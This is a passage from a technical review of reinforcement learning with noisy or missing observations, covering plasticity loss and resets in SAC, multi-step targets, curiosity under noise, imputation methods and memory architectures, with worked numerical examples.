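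Each run lasted one million steps. Bordne and Biedenkapp used five random seeds for each configuration and tried replay ratios (learning updates per environment step) of 1, 4 and 8.

They also measured the critic's plasticity throughout training. Their probe takes the network's current predictions, adds a random offset to each one and trains the network on the results for a fixed number of steps. The offset is sin(ε), with ε drawn uniformly between 0 and 2π. Plasticity is then the fraction of the initial error that this training removes:

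plasticity = (loss before − loss after) ÷ loss before

The average squared offset is 1/2, so the loss always starts near 0.5. If training reduces the loss to 0.1, the plasticity is 0.8. An earlier version of the probe placed all targets around the network's average prediction, so the starting loss depended on how much the predictions varied. Starting from nearly the same loss each time makes measurements from different stages of training comparable.

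### Effects on performance

Mild observation noise sharply reduced ordinary SAC's scores on quadruped-run and humanoid-walk, while action noise caused a noticeable drop only at larger magnitudes. Bordne and Biedenkapp point out that the two noise scales aren't directly comparable, because action noise passes through the robot's dynamics before it affects the next state.

Adding resets, layer normalisation or both improved the final scores on the two harder tasks but not on walker-run. The gains were largest on quadruped-run, where ordinary SAC deteriorated quickly. On humanoid-walk, all four versions of SAC had similar final scores at the highest noise level, a standard deviation of 0.05. Across the three tasks together, the advantage of resets over ordinary SAC grew with observation noise, as predicted. Under action noise, the advantage persisted but did not grow.

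The growing advantage depends partly on how Bordne and Biedenkapp normalised the scores. For each task and noise level, they set a random agent's score to 0 and the best configuration's average to 1. Suppose a random agent scores 0, and resets raise the score from 700 to 800 without noise and from 100 to 200 with noise. The gain is 100 points both times, but on the normalised scale it rises from 0.125 to 0.5. They chose this scale because they consider an equal gap more important when noise leaves less to gain. Their aggregate result therefore shows that the advantage grows as a share of the achievable score, but not necessarily in points.

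The gains from resets show that lost information can't explain all of ordinary SAC's shortfall. Agents with and without resets receive the same noisy readings, and neither kind has memory, so a higher score with resets means that ordinary SAC failed to learn a policy that was available to it. The remaining shortfall is harder to interpret because Bordne and Biedenkapp don't specify whether they added noise during evaluation. They say only that they tested each agent for five episodes in a "separately seeded evaluation environment". If that environment added noise, some of the shortfall is inevitable because the readings carry less information. Otherwise, the shortfall may include a loss from applying a policy suited to noisy readings to clean ones.

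Bordne and Biedenkapp say the drop in SAC's scores confirms that noise does more damage during training than during testing. They didn't test this directly, because they had no agents that trained on clean observations and then faced the same noise. The comparison between learning methods is better evidence that noise disrupts learning.

### Diverging Q-values

Bordne and Biedenkapp tracked the highest Q-value in each training batch to look for unstable value estimates. On quadruped-run with observation noise of 0.05 and a replay ratio of 4, the Q-values of ordinary SAC grew dramatically, and training never recovered. Rewards on these tasks lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the discount factor is 0.99, so the true discounted return can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100, apart from the bonus that SAC adds for varied actions. Estimates that keep growing past this limit are higher than any return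 the agent could earn. On humanoid-walk, noise also hurt performance, but the Q-values did not diverge. Liu and Ma also found that noise made training unstable in traffic-signal control.

Noise in the value estimates can do damage well before the estimates diverge. According to *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), even unbiased errors can make the agent choose the wrong action when the best two actions have similar values. For example, suppose one action is better by 0.1 and each estimate has an independent normal error. The worse action looks better 24% of the time if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and 41% of the time if the standard deviation is 0.3. The agent then collects data with a worse policy, so the errors also affect what it can learn afterwards.

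The same errors add to the overestimation described earlier. In a small test problem in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025), overestimation grew with the standard deviation of the noise and shrank when the actions had clearly different values. This supports the claim that noisy estimates inflate Q-values, but it doesn't show how much observation noise contributes to noisy estimates in a task like quadruped-run.

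### Is lost plasticity the cause?

Bordne and Biedenkapp compared each run's average plasticity with its final score, and the relationship differed by task. On quadruped-run, most runs that did no better than a random agent had suffered a catastrophic loss of plasticity, and this loss became more common as the noise increased. The link was weaker on humanoid-walk, where many agents with only a mild loss failed under strong noise and some failed without any noise. On walker-run, by contrast, agents trained with observation noise kept more plasticity on average, and those with higher plasticity scored slightly lower. Bordne and Biedenkapp suggest that noise made this easier task just hard enough to stop agents from settling early on simple behaviour.

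A correlation like the one on quadruped-run could arise even if plasticity loss didn't cause the failures. Diverging Q-values give the network enormous targets, which can destroy both its plasticity and its policy. The average also covers the whole run, so it includes any plasticity the network lost after it failed. Because the comparison pools runs with and without resets, a method that raised plasticity and scores through separate mechanisms would still produce a correlation.

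The timing somewhat supports the hypothesis. Plasticity fell most in the earliest part of training, when a loss could affect everything that followed, and noise made this fall worse. With resets alone, the drop after each reset shrank until it was negligible. With layer normalisation added, a drop still followed every reset. This combination scored lower than resets alone at all three levels of observation noise, but higher under action noise.

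The interventions don't isolate plasticity either. A reset restores plasticity, but it also erases inflated Q-values and evens out the weight of early samples. Layer normalisation mainly prevented divergence and allowed some loss of plasticity. Capping every target at the highest possible return could separate divergence from plasticity loss, because it would stop Q-values from diverging without refreshing the network. If ordinary SAC then did as well as SAC with resets, lost plasticity would be an unlikely explanation.

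Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that, for SAC under noise, keeping TD updates stable matters more than preventing overfitting to early samples. Consistent with this, agents with high replay ratios were generally no more sensitive to noise, even though they train on each sample more often and so should have suffered more if memorising noisy samples caused the failures.

*Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024) reports that both overestimation and loss of plasticity correlated strongly with poor performance, but that their influence varied greatly between environments, which is another reason not to expect a single cause. Three tasks are too few to show which pattern is typical under noise.

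Bordne and Biedenkapp added noise with the same standard deviation to every reading, so its effect may also differ between tasks. Noise of 0.05 makes up half the variance of a reading that would otherwise vary by 0.05, but only 0.01% for one that would vary by 5. Noise that looks mild may therefore obscure a few small but important signals, and which ones it obscures depends on the robot. This makes it hard to attribute the differences between the three tasks to their difficulty. The comparison with action noise has the same problem, since observation noise may have done more harm by corrupting a few critical readings than by hiding the state in general.

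A reading that is almost entirely noise can also make learning harder, even if the agent doesn't need that reading. Rajan and colleagues trained an actor-critic agent to move an object to a target in a problem with two relevant dimensions. Adding irrelevant dimensions lowered the agent's performance, although it still received all the information it needed.

Experiments with action noise partly test whether these failures require hidden information. At the highest level of action noise, 0.3, Bordne and Biedenkapp saw qualitatively similar relationships between noise, plasticity and scores. Independent action noise leaves the problem an MDP, so randomness in the training data can disrupt learning even when the agent sees the true state.

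### One-step and multi-step targets

Aliasing bias gives another reason to expect trouble with one-step TD targets. *Muesli* (2021), a paper on policy optimisation, notes that complete returns or multi-step targets often work better when the agent can't see the full state. An n-step target adds up n actual rewards before it relies on an estimate:

r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ rₙ + γⁿ × (estimated value n steps later)

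Meng, Gorbet and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Study on The Effect of Multi-step Deep Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs*, compared one-step and five-step targets on four simulated robots (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d). They used SAC and TD3, a related actor-critic algorithm with a deterministic policy, and included ordinary PPO for comparison. Observations were corrupted in both training and testing, but rewards were not. Each figure in the table averages results over the four robots, with three random seeds per task.

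| Observations | PPO | TD3, 1 step | TD3, 5 steps | SAC, 1 step | SAC, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2,261 | 5,734 | 4,248 | 6,150 | 5,283 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 1,965 | 1,583 | 2,703 | 1,582 | 2,914 |
| Each reading set to 0 with probability 0.1 | 1,710 | 981 | 2,352 | 625 | 3,373 |
| All readings set to 0 with probability 0.2 | 971 | 830 | 1,053 | 537 | 1,986 |
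| Velocities removed | 1,777 | 1,003 | 1,924 | 822 | 2,049 |

Five-step targets improved TD3 on 14 of the 16 corrupted tasks and SAC on 15. Under Gaussian noise, they raised the average return by 71% for TD3 and 84% for SAC. With clean observations, they lowered it by 26% and 14%, likely because TD3 and SAC learn from stored experience, so the additional rewards in a five-step target come partly from actions an older policy chose.

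The Walker2d results show that much of the loss from noise can be a failure of learning. Noise reduced the return of one-step TD3 from 4,902 to 673, but five-step TD3 reached 3,195 with the same noise, recovering about 60% of the loss. Both versions act only on the latest noisy reading, so neither missing information nor lack of memory can explain the recovered part of the loss. On Ant, by contrast, five-step targets raised TD3's return under noise by only 27 points, although they more than doubled SAC's.

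These scores are somewhat optimistic because Meng and colleagues recorded the best average over five test episodes at any point in 2.5 million steps. An agent that briefly did well and later collapsed would still score high, even though such collapses matter in a study of stability.

It is less clear why five steps help so much. Meng and colleagues first suspected that several rewards in a row carry information about the hidden state. But when they gave one-step agents the sum or average of recent rewards as their reward signal, SAC matched its five-step version on none of the 16 tasks, and TD3 matched its own on at most two. Reducing the agents' exploration didn't consistently help either.

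PPO beat one-step TD3 and one-step SAC on 11 of the 16 corrupted tasks each, despite doing worse than both on all four clean tasks. PPO's usual long multi-step returns do not seem to explain this, because its performance did not clearly change when Meng and colleagues switched it to one-step targets. Allowing larger policy updates made PPO worse on most corrupted tasks. They therefore speculate that PPO is robust because it limits the size of its policy updates, while TD3 and SAC benefit from multi-step targets because these lead to better value estimates.

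The earlier example of flattened slopes shows how a few additional steps could improve the estimates under independent noise. In that example, the best slope for predicting value from a noisy reading is 8, but one-step TD learns only 2.9. With n-step targets, the learned slope is

8 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ)

This gives 6.2 for five steps and 7.8 for twenty, so five steps already remove about two thirds of the error.

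Five steps would help little in Gözel's control problem, where the hidden push lasts longer. The excess cost there halves only at λ = 0.985, when the target extends up to about 70 steps ahead on average.

The dependence on lookahead could also help to detect hidden information. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) derives the values to which TD learning converges in a POMDP for each λ. In an MDP with a table of values, every λ gives the same result for a fixed policy, so a gap between estimates learned with short and long lookaheads is a sign of aliasing. This sign is less reliable with neural networks because, as *Muesli* points out, a network that doesn't use part of the state behaves as if that part were missing from its input. A gap may therefore come from the network even when the observations are complete.

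### When curiosity leads to noise

SAC, TD3 and PPO, as used in these experiments, learn only from the task's reward and, for SAC, a bonus for varied actions. When rewards are rare, researchers often add a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The total reward at each step becomes

r = r_task + β × r_curiosity

where β sets the weight of the bonus. A common choice for r_curiosity is the error that the agent makes in predicting its next observation. In a predictable environment, this error shrinks as the agent learns, so the agent moves on to places it knows less well. Random noise breaks this mechanism because it remains unpredictable however much data the agent collects. In the standard illustration, an agent exploring a maze finds a television showing static and stays there, since every frame earns it a bonus. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

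Noise harms an agent rewarded for prediction error when it depends on the agent's location or action, because the agent then has a reason to seek it out repeatedly. Sensor noise with the same variance everywhere raises the squared prediction error equally everywhere, so it makes no place more attractive than another.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward learning progress instead of prediction error. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), uses one network to predict the next observation and a second to predict how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is

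r_curiosity = expected log error before the update − log error now

If an update reduces the mean squared error from 0.4 to 0.1, the bonus is ln(0.4 ÷ 0.1) = 1.39. For static whose error stays at 1, the bonus averages zero. Hou and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions that include Gaussian noise, the bonus is zero exactly when the agent has learned nothing about its environment.

The first test of LPM used images of handwritten digits, with one transition that always repeats the same image and another that leads to a random digit. LPM's bonus fell to zero for both transitions after about 150 training steps. An older method that estimates and subtracts the noise took about 400 steps and temporarily gave the random transition a larger bonus. EDT, which rewards observations unlike earlier ones in the same episode, continued to give the random transition a larger bonus.

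In a simulated maze with 2,176 reachable states, LPM visited 1,434 states on average when one wall displayed static and 1,340 when an idle action produced random pictures, the best result under each kind of noise. Without noise, EDT visited about 1,276 states and LPM about 1,269.

Hou and colleagues also tested exploration in MountainCar, where the agent drives a car in a valley. They gave the agent an extra control that, when set above zero, froze the car and showed a random observation. The car's possible positions and speeds were divided into 100 bins, and the table gives the percentage of bins that each method reached during training.

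| Source of curiosity bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between several prediction models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error for a fixed random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error for features the agent can control | 90.9% | 12.8% |

LPM lost the least coverage, but its lead of six percentage points over the second method under noise is uncertain because its results had a standard deviation of 14.6 points across five seeds. Using the control also freezes the car, so even an agent with no attraction to noise would lose moves and coverage whenever it used the control.

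In three Atari games, Hou and colleagues replaced the screen with a random picture whenever the agent chose an idle action. LPM's score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in UpNDown, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME had the highest score in Space Invaders without noise, but its score fell to zero when the noise was added.

Noise that affects every observation would still weaken LPM's bonus. In the numerical example above, adding noise with a variance of 1 raises the error before the update from 0.4 to 1.4 and the error after it from 0.1 to 1.1. The bonus falls from 1.39 to 0.24, even though the agent has learned just as much.

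## Experiments with missing readings, imputation and memory

When a reading is missing, an agent can estimate its value or rely on memory. Liu and Ma's traffic-signal experiment shows how an agent performs when it does neither.

### Undetected vehicles at a junction

Liu and Ma simulated a junction with four approaches of three lanes each. During a one-hour episode, east–west traffic grows while north–south traffic declines. Every six seconds, a deep Q-network chooses which of four traffic movements gets a green light. Its input is 965 numbers giving the occupancy of each road cell, the current signal phase and how long that phase has lasted. The reward for a step is (80 − q) ÷ 80, where q is the number of vehicles queuing, so a score of zero corresponds to an average queue of 80 vehicles.

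Each vehicle went undetected with probability p, in which case its cell appeared empty. The last column of the table gives the values of a curve that Liu and Ma fitted to the scores.

| Vehicles undetected | Mean score | Standard deviation | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 409.9 | 3.8 | 395.6 |
| 30% | 398.4 | 9.0 | 393.7 |
| 50% | 376.3 | 9.6 | 386.5 |
| 70% | 348.6 | 13.3 | 354.0 |
| 80% | 292.5 | 26.4 | 307.4 |
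| 90% | 231.6 | 47.6 | 208.7 |

The score fell by only 8% when half the vehicles were undetected. One likely reason is that the agent doesn't need an exact count to tell which queue is longer. Suppose 20 vehicles are waiting in one direction and 10 in the other. If each vehicle has a 50% chance of detection, the shorter queue appears longer only 2% of the time. If the chance is 10%, this happens 17% of the time, and the two queues appear equal another 21% of the time.

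Which readings are missing also matters. In another test, Liu and Ma hid the far end of every lane to simulate a camera with limited range. The score dropped sharply only when they hid more than 70% of each 400-metre lane, because distant vehicles have little effect on which light should be green now.

The fitted curve is

S = a (1 − e^(−λ(1 − p)))

with a = 395.8 and λ = 7.493. Liu and Ma derive it by assuming that the agent must recognise many separate patterns in its data. If a pattern would appear λ times on average in complete data, it appears λ(1 − p) times when a fraction p is missing. By the Poisson distribution, the agent then never sees it with probability e^(−λ(1 − p)). The score is assumed to be proportional to the number of patterns the agent has seen.

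Liu and Ma fitted the same curve to a language task, in which a model classified sentences with missing words, and obtained a λ of 3.517. The traffic task had a higher λ, which means that its score stays near its maximum as more data go missing. With half the data missing, the language score fell by 16%, twice the loss in the traffic task. Liu and Ma nevertheless interpret the higher λ for traffic as greater sensitivity to corruption.

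The curve also reaches zero when every vehicle is undetected, which understates what an agent could achieve. The trained agent beat an optimised fixed-timing signal only when fewer than 80% of vehicles were undetected, so the fixed signal must have scored roughly 300. An agent that sees the current phase and its duration could run a similar cycle without any detectors, as long as the green times are multiples of six seconds. The score of 231.6 with 90% of vehicles undetected therefore probably reflects a failure to learn as well as lost information.

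### Why the noise result is not a direct comparison

Liu and Ma also tested noise by replacing each cell's value with a random 0 or 1 with probability p. Above 10% noise, the agent did worse than the fixed-timing signal, and its training and scores became unstable. They conclude that noise is more harmful than missing data.

However, their noise condition also corrupted the rewards, whereas the missing-vehicle condition did not. Wrong rewards can disrupt learning even when the agent sees the state perfectly, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from noisy observations.

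The two percentages also represent different amounts of corruption. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cells contain a vehicle. If 10% of vehicles go undetected, 10 cells are wrong. With 10% noise, 100 cells receive random values. About 90 of these were empty, so about 45 false vehicles appear, while about 5 real ones disappear. About 50 cells are therefore wrong. About a third of the vehicles the agent sees don't exist.

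### When imputation helps

Imputation can restore lost information, but wrong guesses introduce noise. To measure this trade-off, Liu and Ma needed an imputation method whose accuracy they could control. They took the true data and replaced each entry with a random value with probability q, so q = 0 represents perfect imputation. They then calculated the advantage

A(p, q) = score with imputation − score without it

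for many combinations of p and q and plotted the results as a map.

In the traffic task, imputation helped most when many vehicles were undetected and the guesses were accurate. It helped only when its error rate (q) was well below the rate of missing vehicles (p). In the language task, imputation could help even when q was higher than p and more than half of the guesses were wrong.

Liu and Ma attribute the difference partly to errors that compound over a sequence of decisions. They also point out that only the language model's gaps were flagged, not the traffic agent's. When gaps are flagged, a bad guess can only affect an entry that was already missing. Without flags, the imputation program has to process every cell that appears empty and may fill one that really is empty. In the example with 1,000 cells, missing vehicles cause 100p errors and imperfect imputation causes 500q, so imputation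 reduces the number of errors only if q is less than a fifth of p.

Liu and Ma then tried a practical method that marks an empty cell as occupied if it detects enough vehicles nearby. With 60% of vehicles undetected, the method lowered the score by 22 points, with a standard error of 15. The drop isn't statistically significant, but the method showed no benefit.

### Keeping several guesses

A single guess can also hide how uncertain the agent should be, so Chasalow and colleagues keep several guesses at once. They tested this on an 8 × 8 grid where the agent receives 100 for reaching the goal, −1 for each step and −10 for stepping into water. The shortest route crosses a narrow bridge, but random wind can blow the agent off course and the water sometimes floods more squares. The state consists of two coordinates and a colour that indicates nearby water. Any of these three features can be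 missing, and missing values are flagged, but the agent always receives its reward.

The algorithm maintains K versions of the recent past, which Chasalow and colleagues call imputation pathways. At each step, it does the following:

1. For each pathway, it draws values for the missing features from a learned transition model, given the features that did arrive, the pathway's previous state and the last action.
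2. It finds the best action for each of the K completed states and picks one of these K actions at random. Occasionally, it explores with a random action instead.
3. It makes one Q-learning update per pathway, each with a learning rate of α/K.
4. It updates the transition model. The "conservative" version counts only transitions in which every feature arrived. The "synthetic" version also counts imputed transitions, each with a weight of 1/K.

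If K is 10 and seven pathways favour going right, the agent goes right with probability 0.7. With α = 0.1, each pathway moves its Q-value by 1% of the difference from the target. If all ten agree on the state, the same entry moves by nearly 10% of the difference, almost as much as in an ordinary update. If they disagree, the algorithm spreads the correction over several entries. Whenever a complete observation arrives, all pathways return to the same state.

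Chasalow and colleagues compared this method with several simpler ones:

- taking a random action whenever any feature is missing
- reusing the last complete state
- filling each gap with the last known value of that feature
- imputing a single value (K = 1)
- treating "missing" as an additional value that a feature can take

Each run lasted 50,000 steps. When features went missing completely at random, all methods except random actions did about equally well at low rates of missingness. At higher rates, ten pathways gave the highest reward, the shortest routes and the fewest steps in the water. Increasing the number of pathways from one to five clearly helped, and increasing it from five to ten helped less.

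Single imputation did better than the simpler methods when each feature was missing up to 40% of the time, but performed very poorly above that. A wrong guess about the current state leads to a wrong guess about the next one, and it may be some time before a complete observation corrects the error. All three features arrive together about once every 5 steps when each is missing 40% of the time, but only about once every 16 steps at 60%. With ten pathways instead of one, a wrong guess usually affects only a tenth of each update and of the votes.

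Chasalow and colleagues suggest that in the conservative version, single imputation also fails because the transition model rarely gets new data. The model is updated with a transition only if all six of its features arrive, which happens 0.4% of the time when each feature has a 60% chance of being missing. But the conservative version with ten pathways faced the same restriction and still did well, so scarce data can't be the whole explanation.

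Multiple imputation has its own bias, which Chasalow and colleagues calculate for a simplified problem with independent one-step decisions. If a guess carries no information about the true state beyond what the observed features provide, the expected reward estimate for an action in state s is

true reward in s + (average reward − true reward in s) × f

where the average is over the states that the missing feature could indicate, and f is the expected share of samples that come from guesses. If an action earns 10 in one state and 0 in another equally likely one, the average is 5. With f = 0.2, the agent would estimate the rewards as 9 and 1. Imputation therefore makes states look more alike than they are, although the agent still chooses correctly if the order of the actions doesn't change.

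The results are preliminary. Chasalow and colleagues ran only five trials per method and showed each method with its best settings.

### Treating "missing" as a value

An agent that treats "missing" as a feature value can run ordinary Q-learning without guessing the missing features. On this grid, its performance worsened as more features went missing, then partly recovered at the highest rates.

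Chasalow and colleagues suspect that this pattern results from the number of situations the agent has to learn about. The grid has 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 complete states, but adding "missing" as a possible value for each feature increases the table to 9 × 9 × 4 = 324 entries. At low rates, the extra entries slow learning without providing useful information. At very high rates, the agent mostly encounters a few of them. If each feature is missing 80% of the time, for example, about 90% of observations contain at most one feature, and these correspond to only 20 entries. The agent can learn these quickly, though it can't distinguish the many states behind each one. Multiple imputation still performed better throughout this range.

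The result changed when a gap revealed the agent's location. Chasalow and colleagues placed fog over a 3 × 3 corner of the grid. Each feature was missing half the time in the fog and never missing elsewhere, so any gap proved that the agent was in the fog. Treating "missing" as a value allowed the agent to learn this, and it did at least as well as synthetic multiple imputation. The synthetic version had seldom observed the foggy squares, so it often guessed that the agent was somewhere else. It then added these guesses to its transition model, which made the same mistake more likely. The conservative version avoided this feedback and still performed well.

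In a second test, features were missing 25% of the time in the fog and 10% of the time outside it, and multiple imputation again performed best. At these rates, at least one feature is missing in 58% of observations in the fog and 27% outside it, so an incomplete observation only about doubles the odds that the agent is in the fog.

An agent could combine both sources of evidence if it knew the probability of a gap in each state. Wendland and colleagues estimate these probabilities from recorded histories, then compute a policy with a standard POMDP solver. With moderate amounts of data, their policies approached the best possible return and did better than PPO and a simulation-based planner. But their method requires a known transition function, and its guarantees don't cover features whose own values affect whether they go missing, as in the fog, where the agent's coordinates determine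 how likely they are to be missing.

### Imputing a belief

For robots with continuous readings, keeping an estimate and its uncertainty can be more practical than keeping several complete guesses. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Incomplete and Noisy Observations* describes a version of PPO called BI-PPO that does this. A neural network predicts the next state as a normal distribution, and the readings that arrive then correct the prediction. For a single reading x, the correction is

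new mean = predicted mean + F × (x − predicted mean)

F = predicted variance ÷ (predicted variance + noise variance)

Suppose the network predicts a position of 10 cm with a variance of 4, and a sensor with a noise variance of 1 gives a reading of 12 cm. Then F is 0.8, the new mean is 11.6 cm and the variance falls to 0.8. If the reading is missing, the mean stays at 10 cm and the variance at 4. The policy receives both the mean and the variance, so it can act more cautiously when the estimate is uncertain. With several sensors, a reading from one can also improve the estimate for another if their prediction errors are correlated.

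The 2019 experiments used eight simulated control tasks, with up to 30% of readings missing and a small amount of noise. Filling gaps with earlier values worked poorly as more readings went missing. BI-PPO outperformed PPO agents with recurrent networks, even though those agents trained for 20 million steps and BI-PPO for 2 million. No method worked well on a double pendulum when many readings were missing, possibly because every reading in that task contains critical information.

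Part of BI-PPO's advantage remains even when no readings are missing. With complete, clean observations on HalfCheetah, it reached a return of 4,156, compared with 1,549 for ordinary PPO, apparently because training the prediction network alongside the policy improved learning in general. Walker2d provides better evidence for imputation, because the clean returns were similar there (4,352 and 4,285), but when readings were missing, BI-PPO still had a large lead over a method that imputes a single predicted value.

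### Recurrent networks and Transformers

An agent can also learn what to remember without explicitly estimating the state. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* describes two common ways to do this. A recurrent network updates an internal summary at every step, so it retains information from an early reading only if every later update preserves it. An attention-based network, such as a Transformer, keeps a window of past steps and can access any of them directly.

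Vogt-Lowell and colleagues, whose theorem bounds the loss from sensor failures, trained PPO agents on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. They compared a memoryless network, three recurrent networks (GRU, LRU and LinOSS) and three attention-based networks (a standard Transformer, UniTS and GTrXL). Each agent trained for one million steps, with eight random seeds, either with full observations or with failing sensors. Failed readings became zero, and the agent received a separate list of flags marking which ones had failed.

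With full observations, the memoryless network often had the highest return, although the Transformer was best on HalfCheetah. When sensors failed, every agent did worse, but the Transformer had the highest median return on all four tasks. The memoryless network's return fell the most on average, especially on Hopper and Walker2d. The recurrent networks and GTrXL, which combines attention with recurrent memory, seldom did much better and had more episodes with very low returns. UniTS performed poorly throughout.

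Vogt-Lowell and colleagues argue that missing readings disrupt recurrent updates, while a Transformer can skip the gaps and use earlier readings directly. They think UniTS performed poorly because it processes each sensor's history separately before combining them, which makes it harder to learn how the sensors vary together.

This explanation is less certain because the experiments mostly tested very brief outages, while the theorem covers long ones. The sensors belonged to three groups. At each step, a working group failed with probability 0.55 and a failed group recovered with probability 0.9. Individual sensors also failed occasionally. Each sensor worked about 61% of the time, but a group outage lasted only 1.1 steps on average. A failed group was twice as likely to be working at the next step as a working group (0.9 compared with 0.45).

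A recurrent network should easily remember a reading for one or two steps. In a linear recurrent unit (LRU), each component of memory shrinks by a fixed factor per step. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues initialized these factors between 0.9 and 0.999, so every component initially retained at least 90% of an input after one step. The recurrent agents may therefore have struggled to learn to use their memory rather than to store readings. A memoryless network with each gap filled by the last reading would have been a useful comparison, since that reading would usually have been only one step old.

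Other evidence suggests that recurrent networks can store information without much training. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) gave agents recurrent networks with random, fixed weights and trained only the other parts. These agents could recall information over hundreds of steps, and on most tasks they matched agents with fully trained memory. Fixing the recurrent weights reduced the number of trainable weights from 1.12 million to 0.33 million in one configuration. The tasks didn't include Vogt-Lowell and colleagues' sensor failures, so the results don't contradict the Transformer's lead there, but they make it unlikely that the Transformer led because recurrent networks generally lack memory. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the impact of Transformers on reinforcement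 learning as modest and points to the strong results of linear recurrent networks.

The comparison also used the same PPO settings for all networks, which may have suited some better than others. The recurrent networks had four layers, while the Transformer had two.

### A humanoid without some of its sensors

When a sensor is permanently absent, rather than failing now and then, the agent cannot recover the reading by waiting. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Success in Humanoid Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observation*, removed entire types of readings from a simulated humanoid robot that normally receives 348 numbers per step. Their agent used TD3 with a network that processes a fixed number of past observations in parallel. They compared it with two recurrent agents and with ordinary TD3, which received every reading and reached an average return of 4,092.

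The table shows average returns over the last quarter of training, with five seeds per configuration. The recurrent agents trained for one million steps. Wang and Chen did not test them with two types of readings removed because they had already failed with one type removed.

| Readings removed | Better recurrent agent | Parallel history, 1 million steps | Parallel history, 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
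| Velocities | 1,230 | 3,658 | 4,573 |
| Masses and inertia | 528 | 4,248 | 4,387 |
| Forces | 1,284 | 5,017 | 5,776 |
| Velocities, masses and inertia | Not tested | 975 | 2,978 |
| Velocities and forces | Not tested | 1,382 | 1,309 |
| Masses, inertia and forces | Not tested | 4,537 | 5,176 |

The first three rows show that the recurrent agents' returns were low largely because they failed to learn well. All agents received the same remaining readings, and the parallel network used them to achieve three to eight times the recurrent agents' return.

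Velocity can be approximated from two successive positions in the agent's history, which may explain why it could manage without velocity readings. It needed much more training when masses and inertia were also missing. When velocities and forces were missing, tripling the training did not help. Wang and Chen suggest that positions and masses alone don't provide enough information about the robot's motion, but the same result could occur if the information was sufficient and the agent failed to learn to use it.

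The cases in which the agent outperformed TD3 with full observations are harder to interpret. Removing unnecessary readings may have made learning easier, or the new network may be better than the one in ordinary TD3. Wang and Chen didn't report results for the new network with all readings, which would have helped separate these explanations.

### Why memory helps in some tasks and not in others

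This control matters because memory networks can improve performance without recovering hidden information. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, trained agents on simulated robots with either positions or velocities hidden. More often than not, recurrent agents missing these readings outperformed memoryless agents that had all of them. The number of environments running in parallel and the width of the network also had large effects.

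They therefore recommend testing memory only on tasks where an agent with more information does better than one with less, while everything else stays roughly the same. In the game Battleship, for example, an agent that sees only whether its last shot hit will score poorly. One that also receives a chart of all its earlier shots should do better, and the difference shows how much memory could improve the score. An agent that sees the ships would do better still, but no amount of memory could match it. Tao and colleagues tested three memory methods on a set of such tasks. All three did better than agents that saw only the current observation and worse than those with more information.

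By this standard, the Transformer's lead in Vogt-Lowell and colleagues' experiments is good evidence that memory helped to fill gaps in the observations. On Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, the Transformer had no general advantage over the memoryless network when all sensors worked. The HalfCheetah result is less clear, because the Transformer was also best there with full observations.

Memory can help only if the history contains information that the current observation lacks. Tao and colleagues note that memoryless agents already do well on cart-pole with noisy readings, which leaves little room for memory to improve performance. By contrast, *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) describes an air hockey task in which a simulated robot arm defends a goal but loses sight of the puck for up to 400 milliseconds. The test includes pairs of shots that look identical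 when the blackout begins but require different responses, so no deterministic memoryless policy can respond correctly to both.

Liu and Ma's traffic agent had no memory, and whether memory would have helped depends on why vehicles go undetected. If a detector misses different vehicles at each step, a few successive observations would reveal most of them. But one cause Liu and Ma consider is a system that detects only vehicles with a suitable transmitter. A vehicle without one goes undetected the whole time it is at the junction, so earlier readings cannot directly reveal its position. Memory could at best help the agent estimate the total number of vehicles from those it detects.

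The agent also has to retain the information long enough to use it. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) reports experiments with robot policies that learned by imitating demonstrations, not from rewards. A short history helped them intercept a moving target, but in a task where the robot had to remember a signal while it waited, policies with a short history succeeded at most 4.7% of the time.

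A longer history does not guarantee success, because the agent must learn which parts matter. In *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025), agents trained for up to a million steps on a reaching task in which the goal was visible only some of the time. An agent that learned which four observations to keep did better than one that received the entire relevant history. Recurrent and Transformer agents given that longer history also struggled, and their success rates quickly fell to zero as test conditions diverged from those in training.

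Memory can mislead an agent when the world changes during an outage. In *CAP* (2026), a study of walking humanoid robots, a robot climbed four stairs with its camera covered and then stepped onto flat ground. Its memory still indicated stairs, so it kept lifting its feet too high. A policy trained with parts of this memory signal randomly removed took one unnecessary high step before it adapted, while a policy without that training took two.

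## Experiments that train on corrupted observations and test on clean ones

In their literature review, Liu and Ma claim that policies trained in corrupted environments fail to generalise to clean ones. They cite a survey, *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009), but do not test the claim in their own experiments.

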